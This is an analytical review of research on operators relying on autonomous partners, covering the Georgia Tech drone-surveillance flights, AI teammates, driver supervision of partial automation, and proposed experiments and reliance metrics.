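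The experiments did not measure trust, so they cannot show how people felt about being ignored. They do identify an obstacle to building trust through mutual help. Even when a designer gives an operator and a machine complementary roles, the machine may do its job as if the operator were not there. Requiring cooperation prevents this but also removes the operator's freedom to choose.

### Forced use and willing reliance

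That freedom separates willing reliance from forced use. When people use a machine because they have no alternative, their use reveals very little about what they expect of it. In the version of the rescue game where every action was joint, participants had to work with RescueBot whether they trusted it or not, so a count of joint rescues would have been a poor measure of reliance.

Forcing people to use a machine may be enough for an organisation that only wants them to switch it on, but it is less useful for freeing their attention. An analyst who cannot fly has to let the automated pilot control the aircraft, yet can still look up from the ships every few seconds to see where it is going. Trust would be worth building because it could reduce this checking, which dependence alone might increase.

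An experiment could test whether mutual dependence builds trust by offering each analyst, after several flights, a guaranteed score for the next one instead of relying on the automated pilot. If a successful flight earns 10 points and a failed one earns none, an analyst who refuses 6 points but accepts 8 probably thinks the pilot has a 60% to 80% chance of success. If mutual dependence builds trust, analysts whose work had been part of the mission should require a higher offer than analysts who had been equally busy with an unrelated task and had seen the pilot perform just as well. The two groups would have to be similarly cautious, because cautious people would accept lower offers. If both groups accepted the same offers, something other than trust would have to explain any difference in how much they had relied on the pilot during the flights.

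## Experiments in which people work alongside an autonomous partner

No published experiment appears to test co-reliance directly by comparing operators with and without a parallel task, and none appears to use the word to name a condition. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 studies of people teaming with AI. The studies most often examined performance, followed by trust, explainability and transparency, decision-making, and team processes. The review concludes that designs should help people and robots coordinate their actions over time "rather than simply divide functions". This is a caution for designers of co-reliance, who mostly divide the work and hope that doing so will lead to reliance.

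In several experiments, participants did their own work while an autonomous partner did another part of the job. These experiments show how people behave in that arrangement, but those that gave every participant a parallel task cannot show that the task made people rely more on the machine.

### Four automated pilots

The surveillance flights at Georgia Tech are the closest match. Agbeyibor and colleagues gave the automated pilot four behaviours, which divided authority and responsibility in different ways:

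| Behaviour | What the automated pilot did | Who controlled the route | Who had to avoid the rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Flew a preset pattern and went wherever the analyst clicked | Analyst | Analyst |
| Collaborative | Accepted or refused the analyst's waypoints without explanation | Both | Analyst |
| Collision Avoidance | Steered around the rings, even on its way to the analyst's waypoints | Analyst | Both |
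| Search Optimization | Suggested better search patterns on request | Analyst | Analyst |

In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues analysed 216 flights by 27 people. Each person flew with all four behaviours at both low and high load. Low-load flights had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and the automated pilot searched in a simple square pattern. High-load flights had 20 ships moving at 15 knots, and the automated pilot searched in a more complex ladder pattern.

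Analysts identified a ship by moving the cursor over it. They classified it using a long-range camera and a high-resolution camera, which had to be closer to the ship and showed whether it was a threat. After each flight, they rated their workload and answered one question about what had happened. The simulator recorded damage, flight time and every waypoint the analyst set, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

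The Collision Avoidance pilot used control barrier functions, a mathematical method for keeping a system within safe limits. For each enemy ship, it calculated

*h* = (distance to the ship)² − (radius of the ring)²

which is positive outside the ring, zero at its edge and negative inside. The pilot then limited how fast *h* could fall:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

Here *α* is a function that equals zero when *h* does. Among the controls that met this condition for every ring, the pilot chose the one closest to what it would otherwise have done.

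Suppose a stationary ship has a ring with a radius of 5 km, and *α*(*h*) is simply *h* per minute. The rate at which *h* falls is twice the distance times the speed of approach, so the aircraft can approach at no more than *h* / (2 × distance):

| Distance to the ship | *h* | Fastest approach allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 75 | 3.75 km per minute |
| 6 km | 11 | 0.92 km per minute |
| 5 km | 0 | None |

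The aircraft can fly almost freely when it is far from the ring, but it has to slow its approach as it gets closer and cannot cross the edge. With several rings, there may be no course that meets the condition for all of them. An aircraft between two approaching ships cannot turn away from one without flying towards the other. This caused the failures without warning on a few high-load flights. The avoidance function was therefore most likely to fail when the analyst had the most ships to classify.

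### Damage and failures

On low-load flights, the aircraft took very little damage with either the Waypoint or the Collision Avoidance pilot. On high-load flights, damage rose with the Waypoint pilot, while the Collision Avoidance pilot kept it low except when the function failed. Flights with Collision Avoidance took longer. Agbeyibor and colleagues combined damage, *D*, and time, *T*, into a score between 0 and 1, comparing each with the worst result from any participant:

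score = 1 − ½ × (*D* / *D*max + *T* / *T*max)

A flight with no damage that took 80% of the longest time would score 0.6, and so would a flight that took half the longest time but did 30% of the worst damage. Whether they are equally good depends on the mission, and Agbeyibor and colleagues note that time might matter more if nobody is aboard.

With this equal weighting, the Collision Avoidance pilot did better on high-load flights, and its scores varied less. The interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) was 0.163 for Waypoint and 0.057 for Collision Avoidance. On low-load flights, the ranges were 0.083 and 0.069, respectively. Agbeyibor and colleagues argue that a narrow range ensures a minimum level of quality even from the least skilled operator.

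This overstates what the interquartile range can show, because that range leaves out the best and worst quarters of the flights. At least five high-load flights with Collision Avoidance had unusually high damage because the avoidance function failed. If 27 people each made one high-load flight with it, that is nearly one in five, yet those failures would barely affect the interquartile range. An organisation deciding whether to put people aboard would care more about the worst flights than the middle ones.

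Agbeyibor and colleagues describe the damage in these cases as over-reliance, since the analyst could have steered the aircraft away. But the paper does not report how many failures the analysts caught. Five damaged flights would suggest that almost nobody was checking if there were six failures, but that most people were if there were 20. Participants who had experienced a failure said in interviews that they trusted the pilot less afterwards.

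### What the analysts noticed

The question after each flight tested situation awareness, or knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. On high-load flights, 19 of 27 participants (70.3%) answered correctly with the Waypoint pilot and 12 of 27 (44.4%) with the Collision Avoidance pilot. On low-load flights, awareness did not differ between the two pilots.

Agbeyibor and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop. The analysts may have relied too much on the pilot that avoided threats, or they may have been too busy to classify ships and monitor the pilot at the same time. Overload does not explain the difference very well, because the analysts had just as many ships to classify with the Waypoint pilot and also had to avoid the rings themselves. Over-reliance fits better, because analysts need to know where enemy ships are to steer around them, but don't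 need to remember those positions when the pilot does the steering.

But the questions may have caused some of the difference. An example question from the high-load Waypoint flights was how many red targets had appeared, and an answer off by one was accepted. An example from the high-load Collision Avoidance flights was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. Counting red ships is useful for avoiding them, whereas an analyst has little reason to remember the emptiest part of the map. With one question per flight, a few harder questions are enough to produce a gap of seven people. The companion paper reports the gap as significant (*p* = 0.014), although a simple comparison of 19 and 12 out of 27 gives a *p*-value of about 0.05.

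On high-load flights, awareness was highest with the Search Optimization pilot, which required analysts to review its suggestions before accepting them. Agbeyibor and colleagues infer that operators need to take part in decisions when the pace increases, which is the opposite of what designers of co-reliance usually want.

Eye tracking showed that analysts spent more time looking at the control station when the load was high, but no less time when the pilot could avoid rings by itself. This doesn't show whether they checked the pilot less, because the ships, the route and the rings were all on that station, and an analyst could have looked at it for the whole flight without checking the pilot.

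The waypoints are also difficult to interpret. Analysts set the most with the Collaborative pilot, fewer with Collision Avoidance, and the fewest with the Waypoint and Search Optimization pilots, though the differences fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.051). Setting a waypoint was probably not a sign of distrust, because analysts set more with Collision Avoidance, their clear favourite, than with the basic pilot. A better explanation is that they set waypoints to get the cameras close to the ships, and could do so more freely when the pilot would steer around the danger. With the Collaborative pilot, some clicks may have been repeats of refused requests, which would fit the frustration that participants reported.

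Many participants said that Collision Avoidance let them delegate navigation while they classified ships. They also liked keeping full authority over the route, and said that help with avoiding rings freed them to plan further ahead. Designers of co-reliance hope for this result. Participants were willing to leave navigation to the pilot because it could avoid rings. Having ships to classify was not enough on its own, since they had that task with all four pilots.

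Every participant classified ships on every flight, so the experiment has no group that only monitored the automated pilot. Having more ships to classify raised participants' ratings of their mental demand and effort, but the flights with more ships also gave the pilot faster ships to avoid and a different pattern to fly. Any drop in overrides on those flights could therefore have come from the participants' workload or from a change in how the pilot flew. The published analysis compares waypoints only between behaviours, so it does not show whether busier participants set fewer.

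The group has since tried adapting the pilot to the operator. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor*, a thesis summary from November 2025, describes barrier functions whose safety margins depend on how much attention the operator is paying. These improved safety without making the mission less efficient, but they would complicate a test of co-reliance because the operator's work would change how the machine behaved. In another experiment from the thesis, making the automation more transparent improved performance, whereas the displays that explained automation to Army aviators had added to their workload.

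### An aircraft each

On the 2024 flights, the analyst and the automated pilot had to agree on one route. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) removed this conflict by giving the person and the artificial teammate separate aircraft. Sixty people played four rounds of a surveillance game, each lasting four minutes. Identifying a target as neutral or hostile was safe, but identifying a hostile target's weapon meant flying within the weapon's range. The teammate's aircraft could take more damage, so it made sense to give the teammate the dangerous work.

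Participants could control the teammate in three ways. In Auto mode, it chose where to search and whether to look for weapons. In Priorities mode, the participant made those two choices and the teammate planned its path. In Override mode, the participant sent it to a specific point or told it to stay where it was.

Before the four rounds, 20 people read a six-page document on how the teammate worked, 20 practised with the teammate, and 20 did neither. All three groups used Priorities mode more than 70% of the time. The group that had read the document used Override more than the others and Auto less. The group that had practised used Auto more, especially in the first two rounds. In interviews, six people from the other two groups said they had hesitated to use Auto because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment during a real round.

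Both the document and the practice made people more likely to send the teammate after weapons. People who had neither began to do the same in later rounds, so the preparation mostly helped participants find this strategy sooner. Those who had read the document tended to use it most fully, sending the teammate after all the weapons and keeping to the safe targets themselves. They therefore relied on the teammate more for the dangerous work but less for deciding where to fly, a difference that a single measure of reliance would have hidden.

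Preparation had little effect on the average score:

| Preparation | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,275 | 236 |
| Document | 1,287 | 140 |
| Practice | 1,295 | 253 |

The scores of those who read the document look more consistent, although the difference in spread was not significant. Bowers and colleagues attribute this to the scoring rules. Identifying every target earned 600 points, and a participant whose own aircraft took no damage earned another 700, so someone who left all the weapons to the teammate would typically score about 1,300. A team could also earn 15 points for every second left at the end, but only if it had identified all the targets and weapons. The teammate could not do this alone in the time available, so participants had to take some risk themselves to earn the bonus.

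Participants lost 70 points for each unit of damage to their aircraft, as much as they would earn by finishing 4.7 seconds early. Leaving aside the points for weapons, a participant who took three units of damage and finished 30 seconds early would score 1,300 − 210 + 450 = 1,540. One who took six units and finished ten seconds early would score 1,030. Many participants who took the risk lost more than they gained, but the best scores came from people who did some of the dangerous work and earned both bonuses.

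The scoring also determines whether this game counts as co-reliance. Most participants split the map, searching one half while the teammate searched the other. Points for targets add up, which makes this pooled work. But each party's search counted toward the time bonus only if the other finished too. Participants who tried for the bonus were therefore co-reliant with the teammate, while those who ignored it mostly were not.

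Every participant flew an aircraft in every round, so the experiment cannot show how that parallel task affected reliance. Reliance still varied widely among participants with the same parallel task. Some never sent the teammate a command in four rounds. Seven others sent it so many waypoints that they neglected their own aircraft, and they often became overwhelmed, took heavy damage or failed the round.

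Those seven cast doubt on the first premise, because they controlled the teammate even though doing so was greatly to their disadvantage. They were only 12% of the participants, and nobody knows whether more people would have micromanaged the teammate without aircraft of their own. But a designer cannot assume that a demanding parallel task will be enough to stop operators from micromanaging.

### Guarding the perimeter

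In a cordon and search, one part of a team surrounds an area while another part searches it. Talone (2019), in *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, had people monitor the perimeter in virtual reality while a robot searched inside for target objects. This fits the definition of co-reliance well, since either a gap in the perimeter or a missed object could spoil the operation. During the experiment, the robot's reliability was 90% in some environments and 10% in others.

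Talone gave some participants complete information about the robot's reliability and what affected it, and gave others very little. The consequences of the robot missing an object were also more serious for some participants than for others. People with complete information relied on the robot more when it was performing well and less when it was performing poorly. The seriousness of the consequences did not affect how appropriately participants relied on the robot.

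Knowing what affects a robot's reliability is especially useful when its reliability varies this much. If only half the environments suit the robot, a person who always relies on it will make the right choice half the time, as will a person who never does. To do better, a person has to know which kind of environment the robot is in. Knowing only that it is right about half the time does not help them decide when to rely on it.

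It is more surprising that the consequences had no effect, since more serious errors should make checking worthwhile at a lower error rate. But the two error rates, 10% and 90%, were so far apart that the right decision may have been the same whatever the consequences. For example, if serious consequences lowered the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile from 40% to 20%, the operator should still check the robot in the poor environments and rely on it in the good ones. With those thresholds, a robot that erred 30% of the time would have been a better test, because only the participants facing serious consequences should have checked it. The simulated consequences may also not have felt serious to the participants.

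The experiment shows that information can improve reliance while people have other work to do. It does not show whether watching the perimeter made participants rely on the robot more, because all of them had to watch it. Some participants in the two-aircraft game needed a round or two before they could use what they had read, so operators probably need to receive such information well before they get busy.

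### Changing the machine instead of the work

Other experiments with parallel tasks have the same limitation, because researchers usually vary the machine and give every participant the same work. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024), 80 people searched a hidden grid for circles with orange centres. Each person moved a spotlight over the grid while an autonomous searcher also moved across it, leaving a trail. Each trial lasted 20 seconds, 80% of the time a person would need to cover the grid alone. The searcher then reported some of the circles it had found, and the participant estimated the total.

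The searcher's colour determined whether it reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the circles it found. Participants had to work out these rates for themselves over 63 trials. An operator who knows how inaccurate a machine is can still rely on it. For example, if the 20% searcher covered half the grid and reported one circle, a participant who had learned its rate could infer that there were probably about five in that half.

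Dekarske and colleagues studied trust, which participants rated from 1 to 9. Their task could also be used to measure reliance, because participants who relied on the searcher would look at the parts of the grid it had not covered, while those who did not would search the same parts again to check its count. Trust rose with the searcher's capability and was also higher when its movements were easy to follow. When capability varied from one trial to the next, a statistical model that took account of earlier trials predicted trust better than one that treated each trial separately. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that recent experience may carry extra weight. A test of co-reliance would therefore need to keep the order of the machine's successes and failures the same for everyone.

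*Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes a physical task in which 22 people inspected imaginary gas pipes by scanning codes with a tablet, while two rovers scanned other codes lower down. Every participant could do the same five inspections alone and had to call a rover to help with another five. Experimenters secretly drove the rovers, so participants could not learn how reliable a real autonomous machine was.

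Some researchers vary whether people need the machine. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants investigated the disappearance of a laboratory robot with the help of another robot, Misty. They needed Misty to solve the first problem but could choose whether to use its help with the second. An optional stage is a good way to separate willing reliance from forced use. But the optional problem always came second and was more complex, so any change in how people used the robot could have come from practice or from the problem itself.

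Another approach is to include a condition without the machine. In a pilot study reported in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026), participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter jet and had to strike ground targets, refuel in the air, handle the radio and avoid missiles. They flew without assistance, with an autopilot they could turn on for altitude and heading, or with an AI that recommended when to let it take over.

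| Assistance | Performance | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 33.3% | 14.4 |
| Autopilot | 81.3% | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| AI recommendations | 88.8% | 8.3% | 12.6 |

The results favour the AI, but the evidence is limited. Each person flew the same mission six times, twice per condition, and the averages are consistent with eight flights per condition, so there were probably only four participants. If the sessions ran in the order the paper lists them, the AI always came after the other two conditions, and practice alone could account for some of the improvement. The study also measured how well people performed with the assistance but not how much they relied on it. Paul and colleagues suggest measuring the percentage of takeovers in future work.

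### The missing experiment

Researchers could extend the comparison outlined earlier, between a secondary task and a parallel one, by also varying how much work operators have. In the surveillance simulator, this would create four groups:

| | Secondary task | Parallel task |
|---|---|---|
| Low load | Classify ten ships in recordings of another coast | Classify ten ships near the aircraft |
| High load | Classify 40 ships in recordings of another coast | Classify 40 ships near the aircraft |

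With *R* again standing for a group's average reliance, comparing the effect of contributing to the result at the two loads shows whether it matters more when people are busy:

interaction = [*R*(high, parallel) − *R*(high, secondary)] − [*R*(low, parallel) − *R*(low, secondary)]

An interaction of zero would mean that being busy and contributing to the result affect reliance independently. A positive interaction would mean that a parallel task must be demanding to have its full effect. A negative interaction could mean that people who are already very busy stop checking, regardless of what their work is for.

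The machine's job has to be the same in all four groups. It can easily change, as it did in the Georgia Tech flights, where extra ships brought extra rings. In the new experiment, the extra ships should all be harmless, so that they add to the analyst's work without making the route more dangerous. The preset route should also pass close enough to every ship for the cameras to see it. Analysts would then have no reason to set a waypoint except to overrule the pilot.

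Making the extra work contribute to the shared task is harder than it seems. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), people searched for victims and navigated a robot while also doing what the researchers called a "parallel task". Participants knew that all the tasks were equally important, and the researchers included the parallel task in the overall evaluation. But it had nothing to do with the robot and did not help to find victims, so it was a secondary task despite its name.

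Participants may also avoid the extra work. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) reports that when people try to do their best at two tasks in parallel, they often ignore the secondary one or answer it at random so that they can concentrate on driving the robot. The researchers therefore told their 24 participants to put the secondary task first. That instruction would spoil a test of co-reliance, because telling analysts to put the ships first also tells them to leave the flying alone. It would be better to pay the same amount for each correct classification and record how many each group gets right.

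The automated pilot's reliability should vary during each flight, as the robot's did in the cordon and search. It might be reliable in clear weather and unreliable in rain, with all the analysts knowing this in advance. With the route on a separate screen, reliance would be the share of waypoints that the analyst neither checked nor overrode. The results might look like these invented ones:

| Group | Reliance in clear weather | Reliance in rain | Average | Difference |
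|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low load, secondary task | 60% | 30% | 45% | 30 points |
| High load, secondary task | 75% | 45% | 60% | 30 points |
| Low load, parallel task | 65% | 25% | 45% | 40 points |
| High load, parallel task | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points |

In this experiment, the higher load increases average reliance by 15 points, whichever kind of task people have. People with a parallel task rely on the pilot more when it is reliable and less when it is not. Their average reliance stays the same, so the effect of contributing to the result does not show up in the average. Researchers could detect it only because the pilot's reliability varied.

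Such an experiment would need more people than the existing ones had. Suppose individual reliance scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the usual 0.05 level. To detect an average difference between parallel and secondary tasks, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 10² = 49 people

or 196 in total. An interaction of 10 points is harder to detect because it combines the uncertainty of four separate averages. It would take four times as many people, or 784. Having everyone fly in all four conditions would reduce these numbers considerably, but an analyst who got used to checking the route on a quiet flight might keep doing so on a busy one.

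## When more reliance helps the team and when it harms it

Giving operators a parallel task could make them rely more on a machine and still leave the team worse off. Suppose analysts who also have ships to classify leave the automated pilot alone at 15 more of every 100 waypoints. They gain time for the ships if the pilot was right about those waypoints, but the aircraft flies into weapons range more often if it was wrong. A designer therefore needs to know both whether a parallel task raises reliance and whether the team then does better.

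### Switching and holding

Research on AI advice has a way to separate helpful reliance from harmful reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, compare people's answers before and after they see the machine's advice. They calculate one rate for the cases where only the machine was right at first, and another for the cases where only the person was:

switch rate = P(final answer is right | person was wrong at first, machine was right)

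hold rate = P(final answer is right | person was right at first, machine was wrong)

Schemmer and colleagues call these "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". They leave out cases where the machine merely confirms the person's first answer.

Imagine 40 cases in which a person and a machine disagree. The machine is right in 30 of them and the person in 10. Something then makes the person rely on the machine more:

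| | Less reliance | More reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hold rate | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Right answers where only the machine was right at first | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Right answers where only the person was right at first | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 28 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

The person corrects three more of their own mistakes but gives up two more correct answers, for a net gain of one case. That gain disappears if giving up a correct answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as keeping a wrong one. If it does twice as much harm, the total harm rises from 6 + (2 × 6) = 18 to 3 + (2 × 8) = 19. The result also depends on the mix of cases. With 20 of each, the same change in behaviour would reduce the number of right answers from 24 to 22.

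Accepting the machine's answer every time would get 30 right, more than either pair of rates achieves. Schemmer and colleagues explain that if the machine's errors are random, nobody can spot them, so people should always rely on whichever party is better on average. If the errors follow a pattern, someone who learns it can do better than either party alone. In the example, a person with a switch rate of 0.9 does better than the machine alone only if their hold rate is above 0.3.

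This trade-off also occurs in experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the switch rate by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations that only listed features. They also lowered the hold rate by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. Both ranges are wide, so either effect could be trivial or large.

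*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). The paper warns against taking the gain as a sign that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. A parallel task could likewise improve a team's results by making the operator accept more of a mostly reliable machine's output, without making the operator better at judging it.

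### When the machine acts instead of advising

Calculating these rates requires a first answer from the person, but an analyst who is busy with ships never plots a route. Researchers could ask for one before each waypoint, but the analyst would then be doing the pilot's job with attention meant for the ships. Raees and Papangelis note the same difficulty when advice appears together with the question, because people have no earlier answer to switch from.

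Timing is also a problem. Someone answering a question can usually change a bad answer until they submit it, but a waypoint that would have saved the aircraft may be useless ten seconds later. For a machine that acts, it makes more sense to introduce failures in a simulator and count how many the operator catches in time and how often the operator interferes when nothing is wrong. These counts show whether the operator's involvement protects the mission, though not what the operator would have done alone.

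Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, offer a measure that does not need a first answer. They record everything a person does on a computer and divide it into steps. For each step in which the person used an AI tool, a language model estimates the steps that an average user would have needed without it. If the work took *n* steps and would have taken *m* by hand, then

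offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

A programmer who takes 60 steps to finish a task that would have taken 100 by hand scores 0.4. The result depends on the language model's estimates, although human judges found more than 85% of a sample of these plausible.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers, who had either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. Developers with one hour averaged 0.451, and those with four hours averaged 0.308 (*p* = 0.018). Neither the share of code that came from the AI nor the developers' ratings of their own mental load differed significantly between the groups. The result fits the premise that people who are short of time leave more to the machine, although time pressure is not the same as a parallel task.

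To judge whether the reliance was excessive, the researchers asked each developer ten questions about how their own application worked. Developers with higher offloading scores understood their code slightly less well (*r* = −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out a cluster of people who had relied heavily on the tools and still understood their code. Removing the people who least fit a pattern makes almost any pattern look stronger, so the smaller figure is safer. Heavy reliance may have taught the people in that cluster something, since five of the 11 had used the tools for features they did not know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with the model.

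The score could be adapted to a surveillance flight. Suppose that flying by hand would take 200 steps and classifying the ships another 100. An analyst who lets the automation fly but checks it 40 times takes 140 steps, including the 100 for classifying, and scores (300 − 140) / 300, or 0.53. Without the checks, the score is 0.67. The score therefore reflects checking, unlike the share of time the automation is engaged. But it counts a half-second glance and a careful inspection as one step each, and it does not show whether the checks came at the right moments. It would have to be paired with a result, such as damage to the aircraft, as Padmakumar and colleagues paired it with understanding of the code.

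### Drivers who saw the obstacle

Carmakers have the opposite aim from designers of co-reliance. A car with partial (Level 2) automation steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it at all times, and many drivers pay too little attention. One proposed remedy is to have the driver help steer. This approach, called shared control, differs from co-reliance, but both need people who can still respond when the machine fails.

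Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag. In two of the three experiments, the automated car did nothing to avoid it. The drivers had been told about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road, but 21 of 76 (28%) still crashed while looking at the object.

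In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues looked more closely at the same 76 drivers. Nine of the 30 who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not. Among drivers with the same training, those with the hands-on rule steered no earlier than those without it. Trust made a much bigger difference. All 21 crashes were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the car would handle the situation, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. Drivers with low trust typically started steering 1.91 seconds before they reached the object, compared with 1.10 seconds for those with high trust.

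The drivers rated their trust after the event, so some who crashed may have reported high trust to explain why they had not acted. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road earlier in the drive. These drivers were watching at the critical moment but had perhaps not been following what the car was doing. Nobody drove the same route by hand, so it is unclear how many would have hit the object without automation.

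Sharing the work may still help. The rule made drivers keep their hands on the wheel, but the car did all the steering, so they had no work to do. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains why real steering might be different. When people steer, what they look at guides their hands, and automation breaks that link. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle had less stable control than drivers who had been steering all along.

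Having hands on the wheel may matter more in some emergencies than in others. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which partial automation reached its limit in a curve. None of the 32 drivers stayed in their lane, and they steered later because they first had to get their hands to the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who is already holding the wheel might correct a sudden steering error by reflex. Reflexes help less when there is a garbage bag in the car's path, because the driver first has to realise that the car will not avoid it.

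The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers, has studied systems that let drivers do some of the steering. In Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), *Design intent gets lost in translation*, 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation watched videos of three driving situations and reported what they would do. Lane centring in the Ford and Nissan systems stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, which the researchers call cooperative steering, but it switched off in the Tesla and General Motors systems of the time.

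In one video, a pickup truck with a trailer swerved in and out of the next lane. Owners of cooperative systems were 29% more likely than owners of other systems to say they would steer to one side of their own lane, and 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. On an empty road, the two groups were about equally likely to say they would keep their hands off. A designer would want this pattern, because drivers of cooperative systems said they would get more involved when the truck swerved.

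But these results measure intentions rather than crashes, and people who like to steer may choose different cars. Most owners in all four groups also believed that their system was cooperative, so if the design does influence them, it must be through the feel of the wheel rather than what they know about the system. Cooperative steering also doesn't guarantee that drivers will hold the wheel. Among Ford owners, 18% said they used the system hands-free all the time, compared with 8% of General Motors owners, whose system allowed hands-free driving under similar restrictions.

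### Sharing or trading control

De Winter and colleagues debate one another in their paper about whether drivers should share control with automation or trade it back and forth. Abbink favors haptic shared control, arguing that drivers who can feel and correct the automation's steering keep their skills and notice its limits. He cites a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who shared control stayed on the road, while those who had handed it over reacted too late.

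De Winter replies that keeping people involved also keeps their errors. Shared control improves ordinary steering only slightly. In one experiment, drivers strayed an average of 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane with it and 8.7 cm without it, but they also drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106. He then uses a simulator study of emergency steering to estimate what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 990 and into oncoming traffic in 10:

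| Who steers in the emergency | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver, with strong guidance from the automation | 55 |
| Driver, with weak guidance from the automation | 228 |

The automation alone crashes only in the ten cases where it steers the wrong way. With guidance, the driver still has to steer correctly, and often does not. De Winter adds that the automation would cause fewer crashes than shared control even if it steered into a collision in a quarter of all emergencies. However, the figures come from one kind of emergency in a simulator. The experimenters had also disconnected the steering wheel when the automation steered alone, so the figures do not measure how well people would do with automation they could override.

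Petermeijer, the third author, thinks each is right in different conditions. When the surroundings are simple enough for the automation to give plenty of warning, drivers can take over safely, and trading control works better. In a city, where trouble can arise without warning, drivers need to stay involved. He also points out a weakness in Abbink's case: a driver may hold the wheel without paying attention. Victor and colleagues' drivers show that this can happen.

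The same reasoning applies to co-reliance. A parallel task takes people away from the machine's part, which helps when the machine does that part better than they would, or when they will have time to step in. It harms the team when failures are sudden and the operator is the only protection against them. Improving the machine does not entirely remove this danger. De Winter and colleagues cite the "lumberjack hypothesis", which holds that the better automation performs in routine conditions, the worse the consequences when it fails.

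### Design choices and warning signs

Designers have good reason to give operators a parallel task that exposes them to evidence of the machine's failures. On the surveillance flight, an analyst who follows ships on the map also sees the weapons rings, and will notice a wrong turn when it takes the ships out of camera range. But the analyst's work reveals only the failures that affect it. The cameras may have an excellent view of an enemy ship because the aircraft is already inside the ship's weapons ring. If classification scores stay high while damage rises, the task is keeping analysts from noticing the pilot's errors. A fall in scores among analysts who set many waypoints would suggest that they are neglecting their own work to manage the pilot.

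The work should also make clear to the operator who has to act. In Victor and colleagues' study, the drivers saw the obstacle, but many expected the car to deal with it. Similarly, an analyst may see a ring ahead and assume that the pilot will turn. To test for this, a trainer could pause a simulated flight and ask the analyst what the pilot will do next. Analysts who can point to the ring but wrongly predict a turn need to understand the pilot better, rather than be reminded again to look at the map.

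The amount of work is harder to get right. Too little gives operators time to micromanage the machine, while too much leaves them no time to check it. In a study by Padmakumar and colleagues, when developers had one hour, they reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of their interactions, compared with 11.9% when they had four, and rejected it less often. Designers should therefore plan for the busiest minutes rather than the average. If the ships take 40 seconds of attention per minute on average, the analyst has 20 seconds left for the route. Along a crowded stretch of coast, where the rings are most likely to overlap, the ships may take all 60 seconds.

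One solution is to give the analyst work that can wait. If the cameras store their images, the analyst can watch the route near the rings and classify the ships afterwards. This creates a backlog, however, and some missions need the classifications immediately. The workload is too high if analysts make fewer checks in crowded areas even though the pilot makes more errors there, or if the failures they miss are concentrated in those areas. An average over the whole flight could hide both patterns.

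An alarm can take over much of the checking, but only for failures that the machine can detect. The automated pilot at Georgia Tech gave no warning when it could not avoid the rings, but software can detect that no course meets all the conditions and alert the analyst. The car on the test track could not have warned its driver about an object it did not detect. Alarms also have to come early enough. De Winter and colleagues describe a Mercedes-Benz system that could give drivers ten seconds' notice, partly because it worked only on certain motorways at up to 60 km/h. If an analyst needs 30 seconds to leave one task and understand another, an aircraft flying at 3 km per minute covers 1.5 km in that time, so the alarm has to sound when the aircraft is at least 1.5 km from the ring.

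False alarms can undo these benefits. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers describe warnings to hold the wheel when they were already holding it. One driver did not use the automation for about a month after the car braked hard on a clear motorway. On the surveillance flight, signs of the same problem would be analysts muting the alarm or still checking the route just as often while it is silent. Engineers should also look for failures that happened without an alarm, since operators who have learned to rely on silence are especially likely to miss them.

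Where alarms cannot be trusted to catch a failure, the operator has to look back at regular intervals. The longest safe interval depends on how quickly a failure becomes harmful:

longest interval between looks = time from first visible sign to damage − time needed to respond

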